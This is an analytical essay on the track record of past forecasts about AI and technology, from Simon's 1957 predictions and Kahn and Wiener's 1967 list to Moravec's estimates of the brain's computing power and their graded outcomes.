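On 14 November 1957, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a lecture at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the lecture as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The quotations in the table follow the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

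| By 1967 | Grade | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | False | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | False | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s |
| A computer will "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Undecidable | Simon never specified which critics, or how many |
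| "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements about them | False | Such theories became influential but never the majority |

Simon based these predictions on existing programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", though he warned that successful examples were "still very few". His evidence on chess was especially thin. According to Dr. Dobb's, the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote took more than an hour per move. In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, someone who had read about this program recalls laughing at the prediction because he knew too much about chess. Even in the early 1980s, only the best computers played at master level, according to *ComputerChess History*. A machine did eventually beat the champion, but it took forty years instead of the ten Simon had predicted.

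He also said that "in a visible future" machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This was the most ambitious claim in the lecture, and nobody can grade it because he gave no date.

The predictions people quote most often are in some ways less reliable evidence than these four. Muehlhauser (2016) found the original sources of many early AI predictions and read them in context. One was Simon's claim that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but he first made it in 1960. The prediction was wrong whether the twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985.

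Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But Simon was describing comparative advantage, which people would keep in the jobs where machines outperformed them by the smallest margin, even if machines could do every job. Simon also separated the two questions, saying what machines could do "technologically" before turning to what people would do "economically". The context makes his economic forecast more modest but does little to soften the technological one.

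Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, so this should have happened by 1997 at the latest, but it did not.

*Life* magazine published an even bolder prediction in 1970. In an article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to distrust Darrach. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight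 corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that nobody demonstrated anything to Darrach during his visit.

Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. In April 1972, McCarthy told Michie that nobody knew how long it would take because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. But the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's view is from 1981. The 1970 quotation should probably not count as part of Minsky's track record, which already includes a bad forecast from 1967.

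The statistician I. J. Good made a more careful series of forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected a machine capable of setting off explosive progress in science by 1978. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years. His expected date had moved 16 years later in eight years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

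### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Many early researchers thought that whatever made a good chess player would also explain the rest of intelligence. If so, progress in chess was progress towards a thinking machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this reasoning in a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he later expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do*. He compared people who claimed such progress to a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is getting closer to the moon. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called the error the "first-step fallacy", which is to see a simple program work and assume that the same approach will eventually produce practical machine intelligence.

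A first step can mislead because the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially with the length of the problem. If every chess position offers about 30 legal moves, there are

$$30^4 = 810{,}000$$

ways to play the next four moves (counting each player's move separately) and $30^6$, or 729 million, ways to play the next six. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only about two moves further ahead by plain search. At Moore's law's rate of one doubling every two years, that takes twenty years. Michie called this combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of everyone working in AI.

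Dreyfus thought that people mostly avoid such searches and instead recognise what matters in a situation from experience and context, which the programs of the 1960s could not do. Machine translation provided early evidence for his view. In 1966 an official American committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of this, and the government cancelled its funding for such projects. Michie conceded in 1973 that translation had been "the graveyard of many well-financed projects", because their designers had assumed that a machine could translate without understanding the subject.

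Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He doubted that a program could play well by counting through moves, because strong players seemed to notice the important part of the board first. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching. Each extra move of lookahead took much more computation, but it reliably made a program stronger, and engineers found ways to discard bad lines early. In chess, then, the first step was a step towards the goal. Dreyfus was right on the larger point that it did not lead to general intelligence, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

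Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report unconvincing but came to think its criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of his day. Read literally, his claims cover every later kind of program and are much harder to defend.

Researchers in the field had doubts too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI research got its name. He said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, whose individual components had no easily described function. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At the 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make John Pierce,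 a research director at Bell Labs, more optimistic. When Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer would eventually be able to do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

### The Lighthill report and Michie's survey

In Britain, the doubts affected funding. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, then wrote the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (1973) by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

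Lighthill divided AI into three parts. The first was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or inferring the structure of chemicals, and the second was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had made "rather respectable progress", though they had often disappointed expectations. The third was a "bridge" between them, mainly the building of general-purpose robots. He found its results even more disappointing and its purpose hard to identify. McCarthy objected that this division left out what most AI researchers thought they were doing, which was studying the relation between problems and methods of solving them as a subject in its own right.

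The report caused a loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. As evidence about forecasting, it is one intelligent outsider's assessment, and he openly acknowledged how little time he had spent on it. His harshest judgment also depends on how he divided the field, since he rated progress in the areas with practical aims much more favorably.

A survey from the same period is more useful. In 1972 Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results as follows:

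- 27% expected it within 20 years.
- 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% expected it to take more than 50 years.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* states instead that almost all participants expected it to take over twenty years, which seems inconsistent with the 27%. The discrepancy may come from different interpretations of the answer "20 years". Either way, most of the field was far more cautious than Simon or Minsky had been.

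Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 answers to this question. Their median was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, which typically gave thirty to forty. The comparison is rough because the poll seems to have offered only five answers, with none between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected thirty-five years had to round up or down. It also did not ask how confident people were. Still, researchers clearly had not been predicting "twenty years" every year since 1956.

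When Grace wrote in 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still have been right. The fifty-year forecasts failed in 2022, when no human-level machine existed, so about 59% of respondents have now proved too optimistic. That is a poor result, but it is far from a whole field expecting such machines within a decade or two.

Powell (2023) studied a 1972 meeting at Lake Como where McCarthy, Michie and others discussed the social effects of machine intelligence. She argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate about those effects, and that they did so partly in response to threats to their funding. Her argument concerns social effects rather than dates, but it is a reason not to assume that cautious statements are more sincere than bold ones.

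### Armstrong and Sotala's count

Famous quotations are a biased sample, because people repeat the ones that later looked foolish. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this bias by using a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled it by searching the literature since 1950.

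The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone gave it a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Applying these rules requires judgment, because a prediction like "within 100 years" could be read as a range with its midpoint 50 years away or as a single date 100 years away.

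The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about how people choose such dates. According to one, forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan in 55 cases. They rejected the theory because only 12 of those predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's estimated death.

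The other theory is that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make a forecaster's work important but late enough to avoid embarrassment. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They called the expert figure weak evidence for the theory. They also concluded that expertise added nothing, because the two groups' predictions were so similar. They found the same pattern in the 15 predictions that had already failed, and inferred that newer ones probably suffered from the same errors.

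Both of these last conclusions have since come into doubt. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction rested on expert opinion without further argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), also in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still maintained that experts were poor at predicting AI, because they disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and psychologists would not expect expertise to develop where people get so little feedback.

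Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. The table shows the share of each group's predictions that fell in each of two ranges.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are no longer alike, since people trying to build AGI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. This may be because they know more about it, or because people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, has only 13 AGI researchers, so 54% of them would be seven people. Armstrong still saw a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

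AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the inference from failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, all three of the ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions have an average lead time of 16.7 years, against 20 for the whole set, even though forecasters' habits never changed. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter lead times than the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found that the lead times were the same, which implies that early and late forecasters behaved differently, the opposite of their conclusion.

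AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated predictions by the same person, added some missing predictions, and compared the resulting 65 entries by period. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar lead times, but all six from before 1980 had lead times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%, so the earliest public forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic.

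Even so, people who publish forecasts are not typical of their field. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, presumably because people with exciting views are more eager to announce them. The original database obscured the best early evidence of this, Michie's survey, by listing its 63 answers as one prediction and accidentally including the survey twice.

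### Was AI always overhyped?

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people have since exaggerated even that hype. His study began from the common view that AI has been hyped repeatedly, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Most early papers in the field did not predict dates. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and few discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades.

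The boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow task. Some worked, including one that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but the database has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. All three came from extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were warning against inflated expectations during the boom. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the boom's height, because they feared the disappointment that would follow.

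On this account, there was only one failed wave of optimism about human-level AI before the 1990s, so the record contains fewer cases than it first appears to. Muehlhauser is less sure what the database can add. About 70% of its 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. MIRI funded the search and had close ties to the last two groups, so a different organisation might have found quite different forecasts.

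His own method was informal too. He read or skimmed several histories and chose which predictions to trace. He also guessed that he might well have believed the optimists at the time if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of study, he thought, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially if he had read Dreyfus. But he made that guess in 2016, and admits he will never know how Dreyfus's report would have struck him if he hadn't known how the next fifty years of AI turned out.

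## The Year 2000: a 1967 list of one hundred expected inventions

In 1967, the year Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of AI within a generation, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred inventions they thought very likely by 2000. Their list is better evidence than famous quotations because all hundred forecasts have the same deadline and cover many fields. Graders can therefore compare the pair's accuracy in computing with their accuracy in other fields.

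Kahn became known in the 1950s as a nuclear strategist at RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank that soon employed at least 80 people. He turned to the long-term future in the mid-1960s. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had set up a thirty-member Commission on the Year 2000, which included Kahn, and asked him to compile likely and possible developments as a starting point for the other members. He and Wiener, a Hudson colleague, assembled five years of the institute's work into *The Year 2000*. Kahn's biographer later called the book the most important single work in futurology.

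### What "very likely" meant

Kahn and Wiener listed an invention if "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000, usually long before. This test was generous, since an invention could pass on the opinion of one confident specialist. But they added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these opinions.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tried to work out what probability Kahn and Wiener meant by "great likelihood". Their book has a second list of 25 "less likely" inventions, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one against mean a probability of 17%, and odds of five to one in favor mean 83%. If every invention on the second list was less likely than those on the first, each of the first hundred must have had a probability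 above 83%. Muehlhauser also considers a lower range of roughly 65 to 90%, but he thinks the second list counts against it.

It is less clear whether Kahn and Wiener meant to make predictions. They wrote that the book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, and warned that uncertainty is usually very large beyond five or ten years. Muehlhauser takes the disclaimer to apply to the book's broad scenarios, because they called innovation in the hundred listed areas "probable".

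### Albright's grades

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list. According to Muehlhauser, the eight judges had a mix of industrial and academic backgrounds, and each independently rated every forecast on this scale:

1. A truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. A good prediction that came true.
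3. Something that might still happen but had not happened yet.
4. Simply wrong.
5. "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts passed. This rule is fairly strict. A forecast that six judges rate 2 and two judges rate 3 averages 2.25 and fails, even though three quarters of the panel thought it had come true.

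The overall result does not seem to depend much on the rule, though. Andy Hines, who runs the graduate program in foresight at the University of Houston, was surprised by Albright's low figure because he and his colleagues had scored about 67% on their own forecasts. He regraded all hundred and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. Muehlhauser did not regrade the list because he thought Albright's method was reasonable enough that a second assessment would add little.

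Albright also divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. None of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defense, aerospace and transport, did better than 50%.

Muehlhauser's estimate of their confidence makes the overall result look much worse. Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave every item the same probability $f$ and 45% came true. Their average Brier score would be

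$$0.45(1-f)^2 + 0.55f^2$$

Reading Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as 83% probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.39, and reading them as 65%, the bottom of the milder range, gives 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. In computing and communication, however, 83% would have been almost perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.16. Kahn and Wiener were just as confident about the other inventions, where that confidence was too high.

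### Three successes and three failures

"Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts. Large companies already used computers for payroll and accounts in 1967, and the forecast was that business use would spread. It was right, since nearly every sizeable company in rich countries depended on computers by 2000. But it would have been hard to grade if only half of companies had bought computers, because Kahn and Wiener did not say how many would count as "pervasive".

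"Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" is much more specific. Communications satellites existed in 1967, but their signals were so weak that only ground stations with enormous dishes could receive them. More powerful satellites and better receivers made small household dishes practical, and by the 1990s millions of homes had one.

The third success was "multiple applications for lasers and masers" (masers are the microwave equivalent of lasers). In 1967 the first laser was seven years old. By 2000 manufacturers used lasers to cut and weld metal, shops used them to read barcodes, and telephone companies used them to send calls through glass fibers as pulses of light. Kahn and Wiener's list of uses also included power transmission, which was not in practical use by 2000, but the forecast still passed because it required only multiple applications, not all of those listed.

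Human hibernation appeared on the list twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years, and both forecasts were rated in the bottom four. Nobody knew how to make a human body hibernate in either 1967 or 2000. The two forecasts were not independent, since the longer hibernation could hardly succeed if the shorter one failed.

The use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining failed for a different reason. The United States had already shown in 1962 that a buried bomb could dig an enormous crater, but the explosion also spread radioactive dust. Safer methods of digging were available, and the government ended its program in 1977.

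The last failed forecast was "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based defense against ballistic missiles. The United States opened one such site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it within months. Interceptors were expensive, and an opponent could overwhelm them by adding more warheads. Kahn was a nuclear strategist, so this forecast fell within his own specialty.

The hibernation forecasts were the only ones that failed because nobody could make the invention work at all. Kay (1998) wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that automated grocery and department stores, another Hudson Institute forecast, were technically feasible but that people did not want them. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares earlier American predictions with what happened. Wise found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately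 than changes in the technology itself. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar impression, based on reading many old predictions, that futurists judged fairly well what would become possible but expected it too soon and could not tell which products would sell.

### The same gap in military forecasts

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a project that graded 310 forecasts and also found that those about computers and autonomous systems did better than the rest. This suggests that computing's lead may not be peculiar to the 1967 list. In the same project, forecasters who used quantitative methods were more accurate than those who did not.

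Kott and Perconti (2018) make a more detailed comparison in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sets of 1990s publications, including a think tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists each graded the forecasts within their own expertise. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system, sold one commercially or used one, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit.

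The average score was 0.76. The table shows how it varied by category.

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 forecasts in the top three categories, which mainly concern information, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. If a score of at least one half counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in 200.

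A small part of the gap comes from how Kott and Perconti combined their sources. One forecaster expected aircraft with laser weapons that could destroy other aircraft, while another said no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. They disagreed about electromagnetic guns in the same way. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the physical group had to contain two failures. Leaving those out would raise its average only to about 0.68.

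The overall score of 0.76 is harder to interpret than the gap. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "possible if research succeeds" to "will be available", which made the forecasts harder to fulfill. But they counted a forecast as successful if one working system existed anywhere in the world, a much easier test than widespread use. They also graded the forecasts about two years before the deadline, so some technologies could still have been developed in time.

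### Why computing did better

Albright's explanation, which Kott and Perconti quote, is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and forecasters could see it. Nagy and colleagues' finding that falling costs are forecastable supports him. Lower prices also led fairly directly to the computing outcomes on Kahn and Wiener's list, because companies already wanted computers and more would buy them as they became cheaper. Nobody had a similar trend for hibernation, or any measured quantity whose improvement would bring it closer.

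Vague wording may also have helped. A forecast such as "pervasive business use" comes true sooner or later in any field that keeps growing, but vagueness doesn't help in this way if the field is stagnant. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though. The satellite forecast was precise, yet it was among the best rated and among those the judges agreed on most. The judges mostly disagreed about vague forecasts outside computing, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kott and Perconti excluded the vaguest statements before grading and still found a large gap.

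The grading also favored fast-moving fields, because it did not penalize underestimating progress. A forecast that an invention would exist by 2000 was correct if the invention appeared in 1999, or if it appeared in 1975 and was obsolete by 2000. Kay concluded that anyone projecting past progress from 1966 would have expected too much in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyle, and too little only in electronics.

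Some graders do penalize forecasts for wrong timing. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study in which Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. For a 1967 forecast about 2000, that means between about 1990 and 2010. Only 14% of the forecasts they graded with lead times of eleven years or more succeeded.

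These gradings also all leave out the inventions that forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, because failing to foresee a weapon can hurt an army as badly as preparing for one that never comes. In a field that produces many surprises, a forecaster can score excellently and still miss much of what matters.

The computing forecasts may also have been easier. Businesses were already using computers, while human hibernation would have required a scientific breakthrough. But this is hard to check, because nobody asked ordinary experts in 1967 how likely they thought each invention was. The steady trend is still the most plausible main reason for computing's lead, since the gap reappears in other collections and in precisely worded forecasts. Albright's 80%, though, shows only that Kahn and Wiener were right about the direction of computing,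 not that they knew how far or how fast it would go.

### Whether 45% is a good result

In his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky judges Kahn and Wiener's 45% accuracy more generously than Muehlhauser does. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. A specific invention can fail to appear for many reasons, so he considers being right about half the time much more impressive than it would be for coin tosses.

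To test this on other people, Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the firm Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The writers had thought a lot about future technology but were famous for their stories rather than the accuracy of their predictions. Arb's researchers collected about a third of the writers' nonfiction, searched it for predictions and graded them in about eight weeks. They also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something no existing trend suggested.

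The table shows the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out predictions that Arb called ambiguous or near misses, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share correct, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

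In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to see each other and to study documents and photographs. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted that nobody would travel through time. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

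Karnofsky concludes that Asimov was impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad, and that the three together were "mediocre" but not hopeless. Arb similarly concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

These figures are less certain than they look. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average lead time of the same author's dated predictions. If ambiguous predictions counted as failures, Asimov's success rate would fall from 44% to 35%. The people who rated difficulty knew what had happened, and it is hard to judge how surprising a telephone with a screen would have seemed in 1964. After Karnofsky had drafted his essay, Arb lowered the difficulty of Clarke's prediction about contacting friends anywhere on Earth from "difficult" to "moderate", and Karnofsky disagreed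 with the change.

Karnofsky also had a stake in the answer. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can forecast that far ahead. His results do answer the claim that such forecasting is hopeless. He goes further and suggests that forecasts about AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because researchers have surveyed experts, practiced calibration and spent thousands of hours weighing arguments. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the three writers worked this way, so we can't tell from their record how much the extra effort helps.

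### Whether specialists forecast better

Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, judged futurists much more harshly. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. The predictions of others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

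Luu found that most of them applied one or two big ideas, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law or quantum mechanics, to subjects they barely understood. This went badly even when the big idea was correct. They also rarely examined their past mistakes, and instead used a few lucky-sounding successes to sell their next predictions.

The people Luu found more accurate knew their subjects deeply and tended to learn from their errors. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50% on his predictions about the technology industry. Luu thought Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders were uncannily accurate about which technologies would matter, though their dates were too vague to grade. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones.

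Luu admits that the main weakness of the comparison is how he chose the accurate forecasters. Every futurist from the independent list did badly, so he had to find accurate forecasters from memory. People remember experts who turned out to be right, so a group chosen this way would look good even if expertise made no difference. A fair test would choose specialists without regard to their record and grade all of them.

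Broader comparisons give Luu's explanation mixed support. Wise found that accuracy between 1890 and 1940 was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Tetlock and colleagues recall that in his earlier work on shorter political forecasts, specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or simple extrapolation from past rates. Tetlock's nuclear specialists did do better over 25 years, though his specialists on borders did not. But Luu's criticism of the futurists doesn't depend on his choice of experts. The futurists also did badly on a list he had not chosen, and his diagnosis fits Kahn and Wiener too, who were nearly as confident about hibernation as they were about computers.

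## Forecasting AI from the computing power of the brain

Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts were about computers, where they could follow a steady trend. From the 1980s, some researchers tried to date the arrival of thinking machines from the same trend, using the human brain to estimate how much computing power such a machine would need. The argument has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs each second.
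2. Project how many operations per second a given sum of money will buy in future years.
3. Read off the date of hardware parity, when a computer at that price matches the estimate for the brain.
4. Assume that the software will be ready by then, or soon afterwards.

If the brain performs $R$ operations per second, today's computer performs $C$, and computers at that price double in power every $D$ years, then hardware parity is

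$$t = D \log_2 (R/C)$$

years away. Because of the logarithm, even a large mistake about the brain moves the date only a little. If $R$ is ten times too low, parity arrives 3.3 doublings late, or five years if power doubles every 18 months. The fourth step has no such protection, since nobody has a formula for how long the software will take.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote programs that helped robots see. The retina at the back of the eye does some of the same work, so he used it to convert nerve tissue into computing power. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains the calculation. About a million nerve fibers run from the retina to the brain, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, and a robot vision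 program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$, or 100 trillion, for the whole brain. Moravec meant this as the requirement for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of neurons. He thought that simulating each neuron would probably take more.

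The weakest part of the calculation is the scaling from retina to brain. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons would have given $10^{12}$, a hundred times less than his estimate. His estimate for the brain also changed over time. His 1988 book *Mind Children* gave $10^{13}$, and *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) repeated that figure. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) listed $3 \times 10^{13}$ for a robot with human abilities. His figure for the retina stayed at about a billion.

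Moravec checked his 1998 estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, was equivalent at chess to a general-purpose computer running $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one thirtieth efficiency. This check could hardly have failed, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded plausible too.

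In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Ten years later, he thought matching the brain would take ten times as much computing power as he had first estimated, but computers seemed to be improving faster, doubling in power every year rather than every two. He now expected $1,000 machines to match the brain in the 2020s.

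He cared about the $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate a person. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset" when millions of inexpensive humans were available.

Several other people made versions of this calculation. One appears in the FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists in the 1990s, and Ray Kurzweil's version gave a date of about 2019.

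### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The table compares Moravec's two estimates with real machines. Supercomputer speeds come from a standard test of arithmetic, and graphics card speeds are the manufacturers' maximum figures.

| Machine | Year | Operations per second | Multiple of 1988 estimate | Multiple of 1998 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech's System X, about $5 million | 2003 | $1.0 \times 10^{13}$ | 1 | 0.1 |
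| Radeon HD 5870 graphics card, about $380 | 2010 | $2.7 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Tianhe-1A supercomputer | 2010 | $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 260 | 26 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card, about $2,000 | 2026 | $1.0 \times 10^{14}$ | 10 | 1 |
| El Capitan supercomputer | 2026 | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 180,000 | 18,000 |

Moravec's 1988 forecast for supercomputers was too cautious. Virginia Tech reached the required computing power seven years before his date by connecting 1,100 Apple desktop computers. His date for personal computers was also too late, since a $700 graphics card passed $10^{13}$ operations per second in 2017.

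The 1998 forecast was close to exact. The RTX 5090 went on sale in 2025 for $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. The buyer still needs a computer to put it in, but that added cost does not move the date to a different decade.

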